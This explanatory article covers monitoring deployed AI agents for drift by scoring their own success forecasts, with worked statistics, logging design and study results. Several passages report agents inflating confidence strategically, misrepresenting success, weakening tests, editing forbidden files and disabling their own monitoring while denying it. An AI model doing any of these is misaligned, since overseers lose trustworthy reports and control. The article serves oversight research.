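# Monitoring deployed AI agents for drift by tracking their own prediction errors

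## What the monitor watches and why prediction errors might reveal drift

Prediction-error monitoring is a method for checking whether an AI agent has changed since deployment. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as editing files or running commands, over many steps. Before each task, the agent records a checkable forecast, usually the probability that it will succeed. A separate program, the monitor, compares each forecast with the result, keeps a running statistic of the gap, and raises an alarm when the gap changes and stays changed.

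*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes an engineer who asks how likely a coding agent is to fix an error in an authentication service. The estimate is 72% before any code is written, 78% during the work and 92% once the repair is complete, but the repair fails.

That one failure proves little, since a forecaster who says 72% should be wrong on 28 tasks in a hundred. A record over many weeks is more informative. Suppose a coding agent takes fifty tasks a week and states an 80% chance of success on each, and the project's automated tests decide whether it succeeded. For some months about forty tasks a week pass. Then the number drops to about thirty-five and stays there, but the agent still states 80%. A single week of thirty-five would be unremarkable, because an agent with a true success rate of 80% passes thirty-five or fewer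 about one week in sixteen. Ten weeks at that level produce 350 successes where the forecasts implied 400. That shortfall is more than five standard deviations, which is too large for luck to be a plausible explanation.

Tests before release cannot replace such a record. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that after release, the data can shift, users adapt to the system's output, and people find untested uses for it. Vendor updates can also change the model. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) therefore treats a deployed system as a process to watch over time and asks, "Has the system's behavior changed?" NIST (2026), the US standards institute, surveyed current practice in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* and recorded repeated calls for guidance on how to do this monitoring.

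Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied drift in an agent that conducts job interviews by voice and video, using 2,611 recordings that human reviewers had scored between March and August 2026. The agent's reliability changed materially even between the releases in the firm's change log. They estimate that after about five weeks, the uncertainty about the agent's current state is as large as the biggest difference they saw across any release. They call this estimate imprecise because it rests on a few step-like changes. Two reviewers' scores for the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, and when the stricter reviewer joined, the raw trend flattened even though the agent was improving. Automated tests avoid this problem as long as nobody changes the tests.

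### Stated predictions and their errors

A *stated prediction* is a checkable forecast that the agent records before anyone knows the outcome. The *prediction error* is the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus the stated prediction. A success at a stated 80% gives an error of +0.2, and a failure gives −0.8. Errors that average below zero are a sign of overconfidence. Five invented forecasts show the arithmetic:

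| Task | Stated prediction | Outcome | Prediction error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | +0.1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | +0.2 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1 | +0.3 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.36 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.60 | −0.16 | 0.228 |

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated agent gives tasks an 80% chance of success, about 80% of them succeed. The forecasts in the table add up to 3.8 successes and only 3 occurred, but five tasks are far too few to distinguish overconfidence from bad luck. An agent can also be poorly calibrated when its average error is zero. If it states 95% on half its tasks and 65% on the other half, and succeeds on 80% of each, its errors average to zero, but each forecast is off by 15 points. For this reason, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models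 to support medical decisions* (2024) measures separately whether probabilities are too high or low on average and whether they are too extreme or too modest.

*Discrimination* is how well the predictions separate the tasks that succeed from those that fail. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the fraction of success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher prediction, with a tie counting as half. The six pairs in the table score 4.5 in total, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The agent that always states 80% and succeeds 80% of the time is calibrated, but its AUROC is only 0.5. An agent can also be badly calibrated with an AUROC of 1, for example if it states 30% before every success and 20% before every failure.

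The *Brier score* is the average squared error, so lower is better. In the table it is 0.228. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark on forecasting where language models succeed, provides a baseline score of *q*(1 − *q*) for a forecaster who always states the overall success rate *q*. Here the baseline is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the five forecasts are only slightly better than a constant forecast.

The Brier score is also a *proper scoring rule*, a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true belief. If the agent believes that its chance of success is *q* and states *p*, it expects a score of

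*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Only the first term on the right depends on the agent's stated forecast, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Moving the forecast away from *q* in either direction makes the expected score worse, which matters only to an agent that is trying to score well.

*Calibration in Context* (2026) gives the general form of this split, in which the expected score equals miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus the uncertainty of the outcomes. (The paper sums the squares over both outcomes, so its figures are twice the ones here.) The split shows a weakness of the Brier score as a drift signal. While the coding agent above succeeds 80% of the time, its expected score is 0.16, all of it uncertainty. When its success rate falls to 70% and its forecast stays at 80%, the score rises to 0.22, of which 0.21 is uncertainty and only 0.01 is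 miscalibration. Most of that rise would have happened even if the agent had noticed the change and lowered its forecast to 70%. The average signed error moves from 0 to −0.10, but it would have stayed at 0 if the agent had lowered its forecast.

### What the monitor should catch

*Goal drift* occurs when an agent moves away over time from the goal its operators gave it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, give the example of a coding agent that at first edits only the files it is permitted to modify, then gradually extends its edits into forbidden directories. They measured drift in a simulated investment fund where every stock served either profit or low emissions, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was following. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. Almost all kept to their goal through thirty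 rounds of contrary news and messages, but several drifted when they took over from a weaker model that had already drifted. In most real work, an agent's actions do not show its goal so clearly, which is why indirect signals such as prediction errors are of interest.

"Drift" may also cover more than one failure. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, distinguishes an agent whose working text no longer contains its goal from one that still has the goal but attaches it to the wrong object. When the external store that held the agent's plan was removed, the agent's rate of abandoning the plan rose from 0 to 1, while errors about the object stayed at 0. The evidence is thin because it comes from a few runs of one game, and the agent never completed a level.

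*Distribution shift* is a change in the tasks, users or environment that the agent encounters. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) gives the example of a weather model trained on autumn data that starts to receive winter data. The relation between conditions and weather is the same, but the inputs are unfamiliar. The paper distinguishes this from a change in the relation itself, as when a new strain of an illness changes which disease a set of symptoms indicates. A coding agent receives unfamiliar inputs when its team switches to another programming language. The relation changes when the team tightens the tests, so that work that used to pass now fails.

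*Strategic reporting* is choosing a stated prediction for its effect on the people or systems that read it, rather than its accuracy. A builder who wants a contract, for example, says the job will be easy. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) put a language model in a similar position. It earned a fee whenever a user delegated a task to it, and the experimenters told it its true chance of success each time. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. Poor self-knowledge cannot explain those claims, because the model had been given the correct odds.

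### From a change in the errors to a change in the agent or its setting

If an agent and its setting stay the same, its individual errors will vary but their long-run pattern should not. For the coding agent, that pattern is +0.2 on four tasks in five and −0.8 on the rest, which averages zero. If success falls to 70% and the forecasts stay the same, the pattern becomes seven errors of +0.2 and three of −0.8 in every ten tasks. A stable agent in a stable setting would not produce that pattern for long. If it lasts, then the agent's work, the way it makes forecasts, the tasks, or the way someone records the outcomes has changed, though the errors alone do not show which.

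Machine learning researchers have long used the same argument. In *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004), Gama, Medas and colleagues tracked the error rate of a program that learned from a stream of examples. The error rate should fall while the source of the examples stays the same and rise when the source changes, so they set one threshold for a warning and a higher one for declaring drift. A deployed agent usually does not learn between model updates, so its error rate should stay level instead of falling, though an agent that accumulates notes or memories may be an exception.

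A change in the gap between predicted and actual success is evidence of drift. A large gap that stays constant is not, because agents can be badly overconfident from the start. In experiments by Kaddour and colleagues, estimates made with GPT-5.2-Codex before any work began averaged 70%, while the true success rate was 35%. A monitor therefore needs a *baseline period*, during which operators accept the agent's behavior as normal, to estimate the usual error and correct for it. The 80% in the coding example could be such a corrected figure, and the agent's own estimate may have been 95%.

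Stable prediction errors, however, do not show that the agent and its setting have stayed the same. Khan and Sadaoui list this among the weaknesses of error-based detectors, which can miss any change that does not soon affect performance. If the team moves the coding agent from billing software to payroll software and it performs equally well, the errors will not reveal that the distribution has shifted. Two changes can also cancel each other out, for instance when an update weakens the model just as the tasks become easier. The errors can also miss goal drift, since an agent may accurately predict how well it will do at a task nobody assigned.

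A change can affect one statistic of the prediction errors but not another. Suppose the tasks become harder, the agent recognises this, and both its forecasts and its success rate fall from 80% to 60%. The average error remains zero, but the variance of the errors grows from 0.16 to 0.24. *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result about classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. It tracks one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct answer, which for a forecast of success or failure is the absolute size of the prediction error. If the distribution of this quantity is the same in two periods, the error rate is too, but the distribution can change while the error rate stays the same. That is a reason to record the agent's stated probabilities as well as its passes and failures. The result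 is about classifiers, though, and would not help with the payroll case, where the probabilities do not change either.

### The agent's own predictions and an outside model's

Studies of prediction-error monitoring use the word "prediction" for two different arrangements, and evidence for one does not necessarily apply to the other. In the arrangement described so far, the agent forecasts its own results. Arjmandi built a strict version in which the language model must log a prediction before it acts and ordinary code then compares the prediction with what happened, so the model cannot fit its prediction to the result afterwards. In a more informal example, the blog post *I Predicted My Own Drift (and Got It Mostly Wrong)*, the AI agent Yui (2026) logged seven predictions about its work and surroundings, two of which were clearly right.

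In the other arrangement, a separate model predicts the agent's behaviour, and the agent states no predictions of its own. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) trained a small network on runs in which nothing had gone wrong to predict measurements of the agent's next step. These were features of its text, how uncertain the model was about its words, which tool it called and how long the step took. The monitor scales the network's errors by their normal size and adds up the excess until the total crosses a limit. The errors measure how unusual the agent's behaviour is, not whether the agent knows its own chances of success or reports them honestly.

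Other systems fall in between. Kaddour and colleagues collected their estimates from a second agent, which ran on the same model as the working agent but had different instructions and read-only access to the code. *EvoBelief* (2026) places a frozen predictor inside the agent's planning process to forecast the outcome of each action the agent considers.

When the agent makes the forecasts itself, the errors can change because its work changed or because its forecasting did, and it has some control over both. Its errors are therefore a more direct place to look for strategic reporting than an outside model's errors, but they are also easier for the agent to manipulate. The agent cannot simply bias an outside model's forecasts, but it can still become harder to predict for harmless reasons, such as using a new tool that the outside model has never seen in use.

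## Choosing what the agent must predict and recording the outcomes

A forecast is useful to a monitor only if someone can later mark it right or wrong without asking the agent. "The repair should work well" is too vague for this, but "All the billing tests will pass within 90 minutes" is precise enough, provided that the operator chooses the tests and sets the time limit before the work begins. An agent can make checkable forecasts about several things, which differ in what the monitor can learn from them and how long it must wait for the outcome.

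| Target | Example of a forecast | When the outcome arrives | What a change in the errors may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task | 80% that the billing tests pass | End of the task | Lower ability, harder tasks, stricter tests |
| Next step | 95% that this command runs without an error | Within seconds | A changed tool or environment |
| Cost or time | 80% that the task takes under 40 minutes | End of the task, or after 40 minutes | Harder tasks, slower tools, an agent stuck in a loop |
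| Side effects | 2% that the agent changes a file outside the billing folder | When code compares the files before and after | An agent that goes beyond its assignment |
| Operator's verdict | 75% that a reviewer accepts the change and nobody reverses it within 30 days | Up to 30 days later | Work that passes the tests but misses the operator's aim |

Operators usually care most about success on the whole task, but this gives only one outcome per task and doesn't show what happened along the way. Predictions about single steps can reveal changes that the task success rate misses. In one test, *EvoBelief* placed an agent in a grid world where it had to unlock a door with one of three keys. Halfway through each series of forty episodes, the experimenters changed which key worked without telling the agent. In the least demanding version, the agent solved 50 of 60 episodes before the change and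 47 of 60 after it, a difference that chance could easily produce. The success rate barely fell because the agent adapted. When its prediction that the key it had learned to use would open the door failed, the system dropped the old rule and learned a new one.

Forecasting each step produces many forecasts, but their errors are not independent. If fifty tasks a week take forty steps each, the monitor collects 2,000 forecasts, and one missing software library can make thirty of them wrong. *EvoBelief* avoids a similar problem by counting all the readings from one experiment as a single test. A monitor can likewise average the errors within each task and treat the average as one observation.

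Scoring a forecast of cost or time doesn't require judging the quality of the work, because the outcome can be read from a bill or a clock. But an agent can meet a time forecast by stopping early and doing poor work, so these forecasts are best used alongside a forecast of whether the task will succeed.

Side effects are the outcomes most directly related to goal drift. A coding agent that starts to edit forbidden directories might still predict its test results accurately, but its forecasts about which files it will change are more likely to be wrong, unless it foresees those edits too. If it states a 90% chance of editing a forbidden file and then edits one, the prediction error is only +0.1, so the operator should review any such forecast without waiting for the outcome. Serious side effects are rare, so a change in their rate takes a long time to detect. If they occur in 1% of tasks,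 an agent that does fifty tasks a week should cause about five in ten weeks. If the rate doubles, it should cause about ten, but even at the old rate there is about a one in thirty chance of ten or more.

The operator's verdict can catch code that passes every test but solves the wrong problem. But it is slow. If the team waits thirty days to see whether anyone reverses a change, an agent that does fifty tasks a week will complete about 214 more in the meantime. Reviewers' standards can also shift, as they did in Zhang and Esposito's study of the interview agent.

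Bad verdicts tend to arrive before good ones. A change reversed on day two counts as a failure that day, but a change that nobody reverses counts as a success only on day thirty. A monitor that scored verdicts as they arrived would record only failures in its first month. It should instead score each task when its waiting period ends, even if the verdict arrives earlier. A team can use test results for quick feedback and reviewers' verdicts as a slower check on whether the tests still measure the right thing.

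### The form and timing of the forecast

The forecast should be a probability, because a monitor cannot score a word such as "confident" without first deciding what number it stands for. The rest of the format can follow the instructions that *EvoBelief* gives to its predictor, a language model whose weights stay fixed. Before an action, the predictor receives the goal, the current observation, a list of known facts and open questions, and the proposed action. It must return a fixed set of fields that a program can read:

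- the expected outcome
- the observable change that it predicts, if any
- whether the action is feasible, blocked or unknown
- whether the action advances the goal, is neutral, conflicts with it or is unknown
- any critical fact that it does not know
- the learned rules that support the prediction, if any

The predictor's instructions forbid it from proposing or choosing actions and from using hidden information, scores or rewards. In one household task, the agent was holding a mug at a countertop, across the kitchen from the fridge. The prediction was that using the fridge would cool the mug, but the environment returned "Nothing happens." A program can compare the prediction with that message without input from the agent.

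The format has no field for a probability, so an operator who wants to track drift would have to add one, where the agent could enter, for example, a 90% chance that the predicted change occurs. The operator should also count "unknown" answers, because an agent that gives them on every hard case leaves only easy cases to score.

In three of *EvoBelief*'s four test environments, another model call then compares the prediction with the new observation. It returns "match", "mismatch" or "unscorable" and points to the passage that supports its answer. The system records this verdict, but ordinary code decides whether it counts as evidence. The code excludes failed connections and interface errors, and it accepts a mismatch only if the environment's observation supports it, not the agent's summary. For planned experiments, the system fixes in advance which results would support or contradict the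 hypothesis. If the required conditions never arose, or the outcome is missing or ambiguous, the system treats the result as inconclusive. A drift monitor can apply the same rules when a test server crashes halfway through a run. It should also track how often it excludes a result, since a rise from 2% to 10% would need an explanation.

The monitor should receive the forecast before the agent's first action, timestamp it with its own clock, and store it where the agent has no write permission. *EvoBelief* keeps its evidence in an append-only record, where the system can add entries but never rewrites existing ones.

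The timing of a forecast matters because later estimates can draw on more evidence, while an opening estimate may contain very little information. In the experiments in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models estimated their chance of success before starting, and on software tasks they did so again after each tool call. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a small model worked on simulated household tasks. In one trial, where it always chose its most probable next word, it gave an estimate of exactly 0.50 before its first step on all 64 tasks. Its estimates from all steps together separated successes from failures fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.784.

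Some of that apparent insight may only reflect how long a run has lasted. When the researchers compared attempts at the same task, the step number alone had an AUROC of 0.750, against 0.651 for the stated confidence. A monitor should therefore collect forecasts at fixed points, such as before the first action and after the tenth, and track each set separately. Moving the question from the start of the task to the middle could change the errors even if the agent stayed the same.

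### Outcomes from a source the agent cannot write to

The agent's own report of success cannot serve as the outcome. Kaddour and colleagues asked agents for an estimate after the work was done, and one model predicted a success rate of 77% when the true rate was 22%.

Self-reported outcomes can hide drift altogether. Suppose the coding agent reports half of its failures as successes. When its true success rate is 80%, the logged rate is 90%. If the true rate falls to 70%, the logged rate falls to 85%, which is only half the true drop. If the share of failures it misreports also rises to two thirds, the logged rate stays at 90%.

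Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* gives some idea of how often agents misrepresent their work. The research group had a language model judge 8,600 real coding sessions against written rules, and a second model challenged the verdicts in severe cases. Agents severely misrepresented their success in 1.8% of the sessions from a public dataset and in 0.1% of Transluce's own. Including milder cases, the figures were 34.7% and 5.7%, but these overstate how often a log of successes would be wrong, because the judge counted any materially misleading claim, even one about a side issue. The judge may also have missed some cases, because it had only the transcripts, and Transluce found that misleading omissions were harder to detect than false statements.

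Agents can also tamper with the source of the outcome. In 14.7% of the public sessions, they weakened or bypassed a check on their own work without permission. Transluce classified 1.9% as severe, although almost half of those cases came from one user's sessions. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an OpenAI agent removed a program's monitoring while moving the program to a new system, then falsely told the user that it had not.

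For a coding agent, the safest arrangement is a separate server that runs its own copy of the tests on the finished work, so that any edits the agent makes to the tests in its working folder do not affect the score. The monitor should also notify the operator if the outcome for any forecast has not arrived by a set time, since a disconnected monitor would otherwise look the same as one that has detected no problems.

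### Missing outcomes and outcomes that people change

Some tasks never produce a usable outcome. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring*, there is no general way to resume a conversation that the company's safety monitoring has stopped, and stopping it does not undo the agent's earlier actions. The drift monitor should record the outcome of such a task as missing, with the reason, and track the share of tasks with missing outcomes.

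Missing outcomes cause more trouble when the forecasts affect which outcomes are missing. Suppose that 60% of the coding agent's tasks are routine and 40% are hard. The agent forecasts a 90% chance of success on routine tasks and 65% on hard ones, and it succeeds at those rates, so its overall success rate is 80%. The team then has a person take over whenever the forecast is below 70%, so the monitor receives outcomes only from routine tasks. If the agent's success rate on hard tasks fell from 65% to 40%, its overall rate would fall to 70%, but the monitor would still record 90% success on forecasts of 90%.

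The reverse error can also occur. If the team comes to trust the agent and stops taking over, the recorded success rate falls from 90% to 80% even though the agent has not gotten worse.

Statisticians call it *performativity* when a prediction affects the outcome it was meant to predict. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care. Doctors give antibiotics to many of the patients with high estimates, so nobody learns what would have happened to those patients without the drugs. The untreated patients are an unrepresentative sample with mostly low estimates, and the sample changes as doctors' trust in the program changes.

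The researchers solve this by monitoring calibration at each forecast level instead of averaging over all cases. In the coding example, the recorded success rate fell when people stopped taking over, but tasks with a 90% forecast still succeeded 90% of the time, and tasks with a 65% forecast succeeded 65% of the time. The average prediction error therefore stayed at zero.

Feng and colleagues prove that this works under either of two assumptions. The simpler one is that, among cases with the same prediction, the decision to intervene is unrelated to what would have happened without intervention. A fixed 70% cutoff satisfies this assumption. A person who also reads the tasks and takes over those that look difficult may violate it, unless the monitor records what that person saw and compares only tasks that match on it.

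Alternatively, the decision may be related to the outcome, provided that the resulting bias stays constant. For each forecast *q*, this difference must not change over time:

P(success if the agent works alone | forecast *q*) − P(success | forecast *q*, no takeover).

If people always leave the agent the easier tasks at each forecast level, and the agent's success rate on those tasks is always 10 percentage points higher than on the full set, the bias cancels when the monitor compares one month with another.

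Neither assumption provides any information about cases in which people always step in. In the researchers' simulations, detection generally took longer when doctors trusted the program more, because they treated more of the high-risk patients, in whom the simulated change was largest. The researchers also tested a chart that weights each untreated patient by one over the chance of going untreated, so an untreated patient who had a one-in-a-hundred chance of going untreated counts as a hundred patients. When trust was high, this chart had no power to detect the change, even though the researchers gave it the exact chances.

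Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, compared different things to monitor. Their simulated program predicted whether a patient would return to hospital within thirty days, and a doctor then decided whether to schedule a follow-up appointment. They compared three criteria:

- average accuracy: the program's yes-or-no predictions are right often enough overall
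- subgroup accuracy: they are right often enough in each chosen group of patients
- overconfidence: the program's probabilities are not more extreme than the true risks, beyond a small tolerance, in any group

Overconfidence was consistently the most powerful criterion across twelve simulated changes, especially when the change was small or affected few patients. A naive chart of average accuracy that ignored the doctors' reactions was the fastest to detect changes that affected everyone, partly because measured accuracy had already dropped when the program went into use. In some other cases, it was among the slowest.

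The overconfidence chart is closely related to the prediction error. For each forecast above 50%, it subtracts the outcome and the tolerance from the forecast and adds the result to a running sum. With a forecast of 80% and a tolerance of 2 points, the sum falls by an average of 0.02 per task while the agent succeeds 80% of the time, and rises by an average of 0.08 once success drops to 70%. The chart needs baseline-corrected forecasts because constant overconfidence would otherwise trigger an alarm. The comparison used simulated patients, not AI agents, so the ranking of the criteria may not carry over.

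Feng and colleagues also simulated data in which chance partly decided who received an appointment. This sped up detection when the change affected patients with appointments, who were less common in ordinary practice, but slowed it when the change affected patients without them, because there were fewer of those patients to observe.

Outcomes are scarcest for the tasks that people take over from the agent, so an operator can let the agent attempt a random sample of them. The agent can work on a copy of the code while a person does the real repair, so a failed attempt does little damage. A program should draw the sample after the monitor has stored the agent's forecast, so that the agent cannot influence the draw to avoid a test.

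These audits can reveal a large drop in the success rate, but they take weeks. The coding agent receives about twenty hard tasks a week, so auditing one in ten gives two outcomes a week. After ten weeks, the expected result is 13 successes in 20 audits, but an agent whose success rate had fallen to 40% would achieve about 8, which is 2.3 standard deviations lower. To estimate the overall success rate, the monitor must count each audited task ten times. That weight is manageable because the operator chose the 10% chance in advance.

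### A sample log record

This invented record describes one audited hard task. The agent stated 85%, which the baseline correction lowered to 65%.

| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Task | No. 0417, bug fix, Python, billing | Shows changes in the mix of tasks |
| Versions | Model, instructions, tools and test suite | Links a change in the errors to an update |
| Question | Will all billing tests pass within 90 minutes? | Fixes the criterion in advance |
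| Point of asking | Before the first action | Keeps early and late forecasts apart |
| Stated prediction | 0.85 | Preserves the agent's own forecast |
| Corrected prediction | 0.65 | Removes the usual overconfidence |
| Forecast stored | 18 November 2026, 09:14:07 | Establishes that the forecast came first |
| First action | 09:14:09 | Starts the 90 minutes |
| Handling | Random audit on a copy of the code | Separates audits, takeovers and ordinary tasks |
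| Chance of selection | 0.10 | Gives the task its weight in overall estimates |
| Human help | None | Identifies outcomes that people changed |
| Outcome source | Test server, no write access for the agent | Keeps the outcome independent |
| Outcome due | 10:44:09 | Reveals missing outcomes |
| Outcome | 0 (two tests failed) | Takes the value 1, 0 or "missing", with a reason |
| Evidence | Test run, request and response IDs, tool calls | Allows a person to check the result |
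| Prediction error | −0.65 | Outcome minus corrected prediction |
| Previous record's fingerprint | 9f3c… | Exposes later edits |

The fingerprint is a short code computed from the previous record, so altering that record changes the code. The monitor writes the forecast and the outcome as separate entries. If a test later turns out to be faulty, the operator adds a correction and leaves the original entry in place.

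## How accurate agents' predictions are before anything drifts

The sample record above lowered an agent's forecast from 85% to 65% because the agent was usually 20 points too optimistic. Studies of real agents have found biases of that size and much larger. A monitor can correct for a large bias that stays the same from month to month. The problem is harder when forecasts are no higher for tasks that succeed than for tasks that fail, because those forecasts add no information beyond a count of successes.

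### Coding agents before, during and after the work

The most direct measurements come from Kaddour and colleagues. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that average 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, while a second agent on the same model, with read-only access, estimated the chance of success. For estimates made after the work, it also saw the finished change. In a variant, it was told to search for bugs before giving its estimate. Each cell below gives the mean estimated chance of success and the AUROC, with a 95% interval where reported.

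| Model (true success rate) | Before the work | After the work | After a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | 70%; 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 73%; 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 61%; 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | 99%; 0.53 | 77%; 0.51 | 62%; 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | 64%; 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 61%; 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 47%; 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

Every mean forecast was too high, by 20 to 77 percentage points. Forecasts were also far off more often on failed tasks, where 62% were at 70% or above, than on successful tasks, where 11% were below 30%.

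The AUROC values are close to 0.5, which is chance level, and the intervals are wide because each model succeeded on only 22 to 35 tasks. An operator would need roughly 600 tasks to estimate the AUROC to within about 0.05, which would take an agent twelve weeks at fifty tasks a week.

For all three models, the estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards, although none of the differences is statistically significant. The researchers suggest that a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewing agent. For example, when the task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser, the estimated chance of success before the work was 45%, because the solution depended on the exact name of a setting in another program. The reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82% after seeing the finished code, but the code failed.

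The researchers also asked for estimates of success a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each run. Claude's mean estimate fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, and GPT's from 67% to 63% to 47%. These declines were almost useless as a warning, because they were about as large in runs that went on to succeed. Claude's estimates fell by 46 points in successful runs and 38 in failed ones. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the run.

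If an operator moved the question from the first of these points to the last, Claude's predictions would go from an average of 31 points too high to an average of 10 points too low, even though the agent had not changed.

A simple correction called Platt scaling removed almost all of the miscalibration in GPT's forecasts after the work. It fits an S-shaped curve that converts each stated probability into a corrected one. This reduced the *expected calibration error*, which is the average gap between the mean forecast and the success rate within groups of similar forecasts, from 0.42 to 0.01. But the AUROC remains 0.58, because a rising curve leaves the forecasts in the same order.

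The instruction to search for bugs reduced GPT's calibration error only to 0.30 and more than doubled the cost of an estimate, from $0.23 to $0.52. It lowered GPT's forecasts by 12 points on failed tasks and 11 points on successful ones, which is almost the same as subtracting a constant. Gemini's forecasts fell 18 points on failed tasks and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's fell 16 and 8. Those larger drops on failed tasks would make the forecasts better at distinguishing failures from successes, but the samples are too small to rule out chance.

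Another language model may not be much help as a *reference forecaster*, a second source of predictions to check the agent's against, because both may be too optimistic about the same tasks. Before the work began, all three models agreed on whether a task was more likely to succeed or fail in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### Measurements on newer models

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found that a model's probabilities of success were much too high overall but more useful for ranking problems. In August 2026 they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give a probability for each. The researchers removed 13 conjectures that someone had already settled or whose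 wording was faulty. The model settled nine of the other 87 in about three weeks, while its forecasts implied that it would settle 54.

The model's average forecast was 51.3 points too high. The table shows what happens if one subtracts that amount from every forecast.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Mean forecast | After subtracting 51.3 points | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 1.2% | 2 (4.8%) |
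| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 10.8% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 21.1% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 31.2% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 38.7% | 0 |

The corrected forecasts are fairly close to the results, but the correction was derived from the same 87 conjectures. The AUROC was 0.714. With only nine successes, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.52 to 0.91, and the true uncertainty is larger because some of the nine shared a method of proof. The bias may also be larger than on ordinary work, because the model chose the conjectures by its own confidence, which favors those whose difficulty it had underestimated.

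The bias can vary with task difficulty. *Blind Spots* (2026) compared models on an easier and a harder set of command-line tasks, and asked for a forecast before the first action. GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. All the models lowered their forecasts on the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell. Harder work can therefore shift the average error by two or three points even if the agent hasn't changed. That is small compared with the ten-point shift in the example of an agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 70%.

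The bias also depends on the agent's instructions and tools. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents scientific tasks, such as using images to estimate how far away galaxies are, that required them to find and run a specialist program. In half of the configurations, the agent had to predict its own score when it submitted its answer. The researchers subtracted the actual score from the prediction and divided the difference by the gap between the specialist program's score and the score the language model achieved alone. A result of 0.09 means the agent overestimated its score by 9% of that gap.

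On the three tasks where the specialist program was the better choice, the average was 0.093 for Qwen3.5-122B, 0.092 for Qwen3.5-397B, 0.073 for Step-3.7-Flash and −0.016 for Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's average is close to zero, but its individual predictions may have been further off. The averages exclude runs that ended before the agent submitted an answer.

Agents predicted their scores much more accurately when they had a full recipe for the task or a tool that scored their current answer on request. The tool cut the average error of Qwen3.5-122B from 0.093 to 0.002. Telling agents to verify their work had no such effect, and in about three quarters of runs without the tool, agents checked only the format of their answer. An operator who gives an agent better instructions or a new testing tool should therefore expect the agent's bias to change and measure a new baseline.

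Wiedmann and colleagues also ran every configuration five times. In 42% of them, some runs finished and others ran out of time. Even an ideal forecaster could not know in advance which of these identical attempts would finish, so chance limits the AUROC it could reach.

The best measurements of the newest models' predictions concern running time rather than success. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed separate runs without a time limit. Most of the agents' predictions were overestimates.

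| Model | Share of forecasts that were too long | Average ratio of forecast to actual time | Typical error, as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | about 3 | 3.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 1.3 | 2.6 |

The ratio of forecast to actual time was roughly the same for short and long tasks. Dividing Sol's forecasts by three would remove its steady overestimate, but they would still typically be off by a factor of about 2.5, assuming the remaining scatter is lognormal. Dividing Fable's forecasts by 1.3 would change little, because most of its error is scatter in both directions.

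A forecaster can also look accurate by luck. In a preliminary study, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to rebuild programs without seeing the original code, and both forecast that most of them would take around an hour and a half. Opus's runs happened to average 85 minutes, so its forecasts seemed good, but GPT-5.5's averaged 17.5 minutes, which made nearly the same forecasts about four times too long. In another test, replacing "complete" with "finish" in the question changed the forecasts by around 10%, so operators should start a new baseline after even a small edit to the question.

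### Predictions about conduct

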